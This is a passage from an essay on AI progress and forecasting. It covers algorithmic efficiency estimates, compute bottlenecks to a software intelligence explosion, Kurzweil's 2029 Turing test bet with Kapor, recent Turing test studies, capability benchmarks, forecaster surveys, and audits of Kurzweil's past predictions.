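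Ho and colleagues describe an unusually direct comparison of hardware and software. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. They ran solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of better software had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

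In other fields, the gains from better algorithms vary widely. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made linear programming nine times faster, while better hardware made it 20 times faster. The ninefold gain is far less than the 43,000-fold gain from algorithms in the example that Kurzweil quoted to Allen. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite a survey of many families of algorithms, which found that close to half had hardly become more efficient on very large problems.

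For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated the gains statistically, using 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted the next word in standard collections of text. Their starting point was a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and training data:

error = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, though their preferred version of the formula omits it. They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each word of text more effective every year, and calculated the rate of improvement that best fitted the data.

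The computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months. Over ten years, that is a gain of about 20,000-fold, compared with 32-fold from a Moore's law doubling every two years. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, or 17 million-fold to 400-fold over ten years. Ho and colleagues also found that growth in computing had improved performance even more than better methods had. Developers' computing grew much faster than Moore's law because they were spending more on each model as well as buying better chips.

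Eth and Davidson collected similar estimates for training in other areas of AI:

| Task | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Recognizing images | 16 months |
| Predicting text | 8 months |
| Translating | 4 to 6 months |
| Playing Go | 4 months |
| Playing the video game Dota | 25 days |

The figures for translation and games come from rougher studies of shorter periods. For language models, Eth and Davidson settled on about six months, partly because the eight-month estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training. Teaching a model to answer questions helpfully instead of just continuing a text also makes it far more useful, but an efficiency figure hardly captures that improvement.

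A measure based on predicting text may also miss progress in mathematics or programming. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this by combining 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave every model a capability score and every test a difficulty score on the same scale. A model is expected to get 50% on a test whose difficulty score equals the model's capability score. Researchers can then compare an old model with a new one even if they were never run on the same test.

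On this scale, algorithmic efficiency improved faster than earlier studies had estimated, though the estimates were broadly consistent. But one score can't fully describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than expected from their scores on a programming test and worse on one involving images. Some of the measured progress may therefore reflect what developers chose to train for.

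### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates describe algorithmic progress as one multiplier for all developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the multiplier depends heavily on how much computing a developer has.

The method used in the 2024 study implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over about a decade. But when Gundlach and colleagues removed the improvements from a small modern language model one at a time, they found that most had increased efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they could not test, the total gain for a small model stayed below 100-fold.

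Most of the missing gain came from the transformer. It replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap widened because the transformer improved more with each increase in computing.

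They then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

| Change in method | Reduction in computing needed |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between parameters and training text, as in Chinchilla | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total, counted in doublings. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the decade of better methods might give a 20-fold gain, less than Moore's law would give.

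The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, perhaps because it leaves out better data. The total also depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3. A small error in the LSTM trend would change the total considerably, and a better way to train large LSTMs might narrow the gap. The qualitative finding is more secure, because the gap had already widened within the range tested.

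These results make it hard to divide the credit between hardware and software. The transformer is software, but most of its benefit appears only when a developer has enormous computing power. Its lead over the LSTM grows with computing budgets, even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that a mixture-of-experts model would seem to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because its developers kept increasing the computing. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same model would always be twice as efficient, so it would not seem to improve.

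Sandberg's idea that progress depends on rare insights fits this evidence fairly well, since one invention accounts for 72% of the measured gain. But such an insight is hard to recognize without large computers. Someone who compared a transformer with an LSTM on a small machine would see a modest improvement, and might reasonably decide that the transformer wasn't worth pursuing. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might even do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. Researchers with little computing power would reject such methods.

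### What limits progress now

Progress in AI software depends on computing for experiments and on research labour, which is the work of thinking of ideas and writing code. If AI systems take over this work from people, labour could become very cheap. Progress would then depend on how far extra labour can make up for a fixed amount of computing.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this with a production function, a formula that economists use to relate output to inputs. Output here is the speed of software progress:

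speed = (½ × computing^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The two halves give computing and labour equal weight. The substitution parameter, ρ, controls how easily one can replace the other. All three quantities start at 1, their present level.

Suppose that ρ is −0.2 and computing stays at 1. As labour grows, labour^−0.2 shrinks towards zero, which leaves only the computing term:

maximum speed = (½)^(1/−0.2) = (½)^−5 = 2⁵ = 32

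Unlimited research labour could therefore make progress at most 32 times faster. By the same formula, a thousand times as much labour makes progress only ten times faster.

| ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | no limit |

Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. Epoch AI, which thinks computing may be a serious bottleneck, pointed to a study of American manufacturing that implies a value of about −0.4. Forethought reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, but considers −0.2 to 0 more likely for AI research.

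Forethought has several reasons for choosing a higher value. Economists usually study cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, so their formula may not hold when labour increases a millionfold. They also look at the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers might become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight human AI researchers, the median answer was that progress would be six times faster if every employee were as good as the best one. More efficient algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same computers.

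Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the largest models, and that more labour can't create the computing they need. Forethought answers that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past decade, because the largest models have grown faster than the total supply of computing. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it did not.

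The findings on scale weaken this answer. Developers used much more computing at the end of the decade than at the start, so older inventions such as the transformer kept becoming more valuable. Measured progress could have stayed fast even while researchers found fewer new ideas. If small experiments also fail to identify the best methods, having more researchers run them will not fully solve the problem.

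The evidence therefore suggests, though only indirectly, that computing is the tighter limit. Sandberg's comparison also supports this, since the number of computer scientists grew twentyfold without a matching increase in progress. None of this shows how much faster AI research would go with a thousand times as many capable researchers, because nobody has tried it.

The answer matters most for a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own software. In the strongest form of this loop, which Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion, progress keeps accelerating on a fixed amount of hardware. They compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the research effort behind it had grown, and found that software had probably improved faster. In their model, this means that each round of improvement produces a larger one.

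But the fast improvement in their data came from a period when the computing used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year. On fixed hardware, existing inventions would stop becoming more valuable, and only new ones would improve the software. So their estimate of how fast software improves by itself is probably too high. They also acknowledged that a shortage of computing for experiments and the months needed to train each new model would slow the loop, though they thought AI researchers could find ways around both.

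Forethought tentatively puts the chance of a very fast loop at 10% to 40%. In that scenario, less than a year of software improvements alone would have the same effect as increasing training compute at least 100,000-fold.

### Hardware overhang

Shulman and Sandberg expected human-level software to have more abrupt effects if it arrived late, because a hardware overhang would have built up by then. If the software comes 15 years after the necessary hardware, and computing power doubles every 18 months, there will have been ten doublings. A computer that costs as much as the first adequate one could then run about 1,000 copies of the software, or one copy about 1,000 times as fast if the program can use the extra power that way. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg wrote that it was hard to make a coherent case that human-level AI would arrive late but have gradual effects.

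He considered the late, abrupt case more dangerous because most societies would be unprepared after years of disappointing progress, there would be little time to make the AI systems safe, and whoever had them first would be tempted to cut corners. He mentioned slowing Moore's law as one precaution, but doubted that anyone would want to. He also suggested developing brain emulation sooner, while hardware was still limited. But if neuroscience was the bottleneck, emulation would create its own overhang.

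The argument is strongest if the software arrives as one complete invention after a long wait. Developers have instead released a series of increasingly large language models, training each with about as much computing as they could afford. Because they have been using new hardware as it becomes available, a 15-year overhang is much less likely than it seemed in 2010.

A smaller overhang exists anyway, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. Moravec expected something similar in 1998. He imagined factories where computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own would do the learning, and the makers would then copy the results into huge numbers of robots.

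A late breakthrough could also be abrupt for a reason that Shulman and Sandberg did not give. If new methods work like the transformer, the same invention saves proportionally more computing when more is available. A design that cut the computing needed by a factor of eight on a small machine might cut it by a factor of several hundred on a large one, and its discoverers would get the whole gain at once.

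But a thousand copies of an AI researcher would not make research go a thousand times faster. They would have to share the available chips with the experiments they wanted to run. Even if they took no chips from those experiments, research would go only about ten times faster with a ρ of −0.2.

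## Is human-level software on course for 2029?

Kurzweil has a good chance of winning his bet that a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. His broader forecast, that AI will by then match highly skilled people in almost every field, is much less certain. Most forecasters who use demanding definitions of human-level AI expect it after 2029.

### Two versions of the forecast

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that computers would pass the Turing test by 2029. He has not changed the date since. He repeated it in a 2025 podcast interview, according to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*. In April 2026 he told a San Francisco conference that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would certainly exist by 2029 at the latest, as Cha (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper Kukmin Ilbo.

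Kurzweil has changed what he expects by 2029. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown* summarizes a podcast in which he set the Turing test aside because passing it only shows that a machine matches an ordinary person. He now wants a machine to have expertise in thousands of fields and be able to combine them. But in a Guardian interview that ZME Science quotes, he expected AI to match the most skilled humans only "in most respects" by 2029, and he allowed a few more years for skills such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays.

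The new standard, AGI, is higher but harder to judge because it has no agreed definition. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the argument that followed when the head of Nvidia declared in March that AGI already existed. The Turing test forecast, by contrast, has a published pass mark because Kurzweil bet money on it.

### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (2002), the wager's page on the Long Now Foundation's website for long-term bets, lists a stake of $20,000. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

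*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the two men's rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people they do not know by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, so a trial includes 24 hours of interviews, six of them with the computer. All the candidates may invent a life history. A committee of three appoints the judges and the human candidates. Each side has one member on the committee, and those two choose the third.

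The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed those of at least two of the three people.

The ranking condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose a computer imitates people so well that the judges can only rank the candidates at random, and each judge names the lowest-ranked one as the machine. The computer would then meet both conditions with a probability of 9/16, and so fail 44% of trials. Kurzweil and Kapor wanted at least three trials in a session but did not specify how many the computer has to pass. The committee's decision on this could matter as much as the quality of the AI. With three trials, a perfect imitation would win the bet 92% of the time if it has to pass only one, but 18% of the time if it has to pass all three.

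In September 2025, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the Turing test before 2030 under the bet's rules, which would win Kurzweil the bet (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020).

### Turing tests since 2025

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the best-known recent Turing test, which they first reported in 2025. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then had to decide which was the person. The interrogators were undergraduates and paid online participants, who played about a thousand games.

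OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did best. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) note in *Who are you?* that interrogators judged it human in 73% of games when its instructions gave it the persona of a shy young person who knew internet slang. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 56% with the same instructions. Without the persona, GPT-4.5's rate fell to 36%. ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, got 23%, slightly more than GPT-4o with minimal instructions.

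A machine indistinguishable from a person would score 50%. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, so it seemed more human to the interrogators than the actual humans did, which means they were relying on misleading clues. The persona also mattered more than one would expect in a test of intelligence, since it changed the model's manner but not its abilities. Jones said in a UC San Diego release, "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models."

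This result would not win the bet. The interrogators had five minutes to divide between two partners, whereas the bet's judges would have two hours with each. The interrogators were also ordinary volunteers, while the committee choosing the bet's judges includes Kapor's representative and can pick people who know how to recognize a language model.

Later experiments have used longer games. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish in Finland. They expected it to do worse than in English because it had learned from much less Finnish text. Each judge wrote questions, saw one answer from a person and one from the model, and gave a final verdict after at least three rounds. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 wrong and three undecided.

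The Finnish games differed from the conditions of the bet more than their length of 30 to 100 minutes suggests. The judges asked only about five questions each, and they were also answering other people's questions. With 33 decided verdicts, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 67%. The program also gave the model the length of the human answer, so that length would not give the model away.

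The judges' reasons suggest that better-informed judges might have beaten this model. In 23 rounds, they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and only two of those verdicts were correct. Questions aimed at the known habits and limits of language models worked better, but there were too few to draw a firm conclusion.

Wellyanto and colleagues set a harder task, in which a system used ten years of messages from a member of their team to imitate that member to people who knew the person. In chats of up to ten minutes, interrogators chose the system over a friend doing the same impression in 7 of 10 rounds, but chose the real person over the system in 13 of 20. Both results could have arisen by chance. The bet is easier in this respect, because the computer can invent a person no judge has met.

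Nobody has yet published a test with two-hour interviews and judges of the kind the bet calls for. Longer conversations should make a machine easier to catch, though the evidence for this is weak. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people compared real group discussions with AI-written ones and picked the real one 61% of the time. They did not do significantly better with longer discussions, but they could only read them and not ask questions.

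Kurzweil has been cautious about declaring that a machine has passed the Turing test. In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced enough judges that it was human for its promoters to claim a pass, but he rejected the claim. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) adds that he expected a long period of dubious announcements before a real pass.

### What the strongest systems can do

Kurzweil's broader forecast is about general ability, which conversation tests hardly measure. Mathematics shows how far AI has come in one field. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, many with proofs that a computer can check. It warned that the results without such proofs might contain errors.

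METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, mostly in software. A system's "50% time horizon" is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. By May 2026, METR had put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about two working days. METR considers its figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this measure can no longer distinguish between the strongest systems.

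A long horizon also doesn't make a system dependable, because the system still fails half of the tasks at that length. Most jobs include work that is harder to define and check than a software task.

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of how well a system copes with unfamiliar problems. Each problem is a small game without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI scored about half of one percent. In September it reported two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra:

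| Set-up | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company's model | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view | 99.9% |

The foundation treats the standard set-up as the fair comparison between models. The higher score is still a real result for the whole system, and it suggests much of the remaining difficulty was keeping track of earlier moves. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and success at small games with fixed rules would not show that it is.

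AI does worse at open-ended research, which is closer to the work Kurzweil has in mind. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results. The study covers only two cases, and other models have since overtaken the one it used.

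OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. According to Help Net Security (September 2026), people had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. AI systems can already do a great deal of skilled work, but they still depend on people to choose the problem and notice when the work has gone wrong.

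### What forecasters expect

Published forecasts for human-level AI differ by more than 20 years, largely because they refer to different achievements. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a survey of experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. The table compares their answers with those on Metaculus.

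| Source | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system passes a Turing test, does well on a school mathematics exam and a language puzzle, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, September 2025 | An AI passes a long Turing test with well-informed judges who try to expose it | April 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General AI": one system passes a two-hour Turing test, does well on academic and programming tests, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
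| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

The institute's dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of that chance was 80%. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute's definition of AGI is the closest to Kurzweil's "thousands of fields", and by that standard most of the experts think his 2029 date is decades too early. But the institute found that AI had recently done better on tests than the median expert expected, which is a reason to give the late dates less weight.

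The AI Futures Project, best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In that scenario, AI takes over the programming at a leading AI company during 2027. One milestone the group forecasts is an "automated coder", a system that could replace all of such a company's programmers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

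At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would double seven times, to a working year of 2,000 hours, by the second half of 2028. If it doubled every seven months, the average from 2019 to 2025, it would reach that length in 2030. A system that completes year-long software projects half the time would not meet Kurzweil's definition, but it would make his date look reasonable. Both projections assume that the trend will hold for tasks far longer than any METR can now measure.

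### Why critics doubt it

Yann LeCun, the neural-network pioneer, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026). He has often argued that text contains too little of what people know about the physical world. He compares a model's training text with what a four-year-old has seen in about 16,000 waking hours, if the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second:

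16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

This is about as much data as the text used for the largest models. Children do have another rich source of information, but they need it less than the comparison suggests. Most of what the eyes take in repeats what they saw a moment before, and people who are blind from birth grow up just as intelligent as sighted people. Developers can also train models on images and video.

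LeCun's other well-known argument is that errors compound. If each token has a small probability *e* of making an answer irreversibly wrong, an answer of *n* tokens stays right with a probability of (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37% after 1,000 tokens and almost zero after 10,000. The mathematics is correct, but LeCun is wrong to assume that errors are irreversible. Current models often notice and fix their mistakes, and time horizons could not have grown from minutes to hours otherwise.

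In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. He has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training but fail unpredictably on others, because they do not learn general rules reliably. AI's rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 count against this, since its games were meant to be unfamiliar. But developers can practise on similar games, and a person needs no special set-up to keep track of earlier moves. His claim is also hard to refute with test scores, because any test covers only some of the situations a worker might meet.

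Kapor gave a related reason in his 2002 essay *Why I Think I Will Win*. He thought people learn mainly through experience and never write down much of what they know about bodies and emotions, so judges would be able to identify a machine that had learned from books. Segersven and Henttonen cite some support from an earlier test on rock climbing, in which a language model used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. In their own test, questions about physical surroundings and experience did not help the judges, but there were only 14 of them. Kapor's objection therefore remains open until someone tests it in two-hour interviews.

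LeCun could be right about language models and Kurzweil could still be right about the date, because another kind of AI might reach human level by 2029. But with just over three years left, a new method would have to develop very quickly.

### How good were Kurzweil's earlier predictions?

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, organized two audits of the predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. For another group of volunteers, the figures were 30% and 57%.

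Kurzweil had scored himself much higher, counting 127 of 147 predictions as correct. *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*, a 2026 post by Peter Diamandis, takes its 86% from that score. Diamandis founded Singularity University with Kurzweil and was advertising an event at which both would speak. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own accuracy.

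For the second audit, 34 volunteers rated 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results, which were considerably worse:

| Rating | Share of predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

Many of the failures concerned virtual reality. He had expected telephone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room.

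These percentages are only a rough guide. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* found his predictions hard to score, and the result depends on how an assessor divides them up. The first audit counted his prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel as a failure, but separately counted his prediction that local roads would still be conventional as a success. Few people would have expected local roads to change. Armstrong pointed out that even 30% is far better than chance, since most specific statements about the future turn out false.

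Kurzweil's accuracy fell from 42% for forecasts made 10 years ahead to 24% for those made 20 years ahead, which is a bad sign for one made 30 years ahead. But a reader who commented on the first audit in 2020 noticed that his mistakes were mostly about hardware and biology, and that his predictions about software, such as machine translation in ordinary conversation, had done much better, though several came true only just in time. The two-stage forecast suggests the opposite pattern, since it treats hardware as the predictable part.

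### A right date for the wrong reason

Kurzweil's case in the bet relied heavily on reverse-engineering the brain, but engineers built today's AI without it. His account of how a machine would acquire knowledge was more accurate. In his essay, Kapor describes Kurzweil's plan to have a computer read scanned books and other printed matter, and language models did acquire most of their knowledge from text. Kurzweil also predicted in 1999 that neural networks and genetic algorithms (which improve programs by imitating evolution) would be in wide use by 2019, but only neural networks were.

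If human-level AI arrives by about 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for the date. He publicly predicted it in 1999, when, by his own account, most experts at a Stanford conference on his forecast thought it would take about a century. In 2011, Allen and Greaves still rejected a date of 2045. Anyone who had planned around Kurzweil's date would have been much better prepared than those who followed his critics, regardless of the method he expected.

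His theory would deserve less credit. If engineers had needed to reverse-engineer the brain, the slow progress of neuroscience should have delayed them, so success in 2029 would be evidence against that part of his reasoning. It would also be a weak reason to trust his forecast that people will merge with AI by 2045. That forecast depends on tiny machines in the brain and other advances in biology, the field where his record is worst.

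Growth in computing is the most successful part of Kurzweil's theory, although $1,000 computers fell well behind his schedule. But it doesn't explain why he predicts human-level software in 2029. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, he said he had calculated that matching people would take "about a trillion calculations per second", and that this would happen in 2029. Graphics cards had passed that speed by 2012. He may have misspoken, since the figure in his book that year was a hundred times higher. But his estimates of the brain's speed have ranged from 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, while his predicted date has stayed the same.
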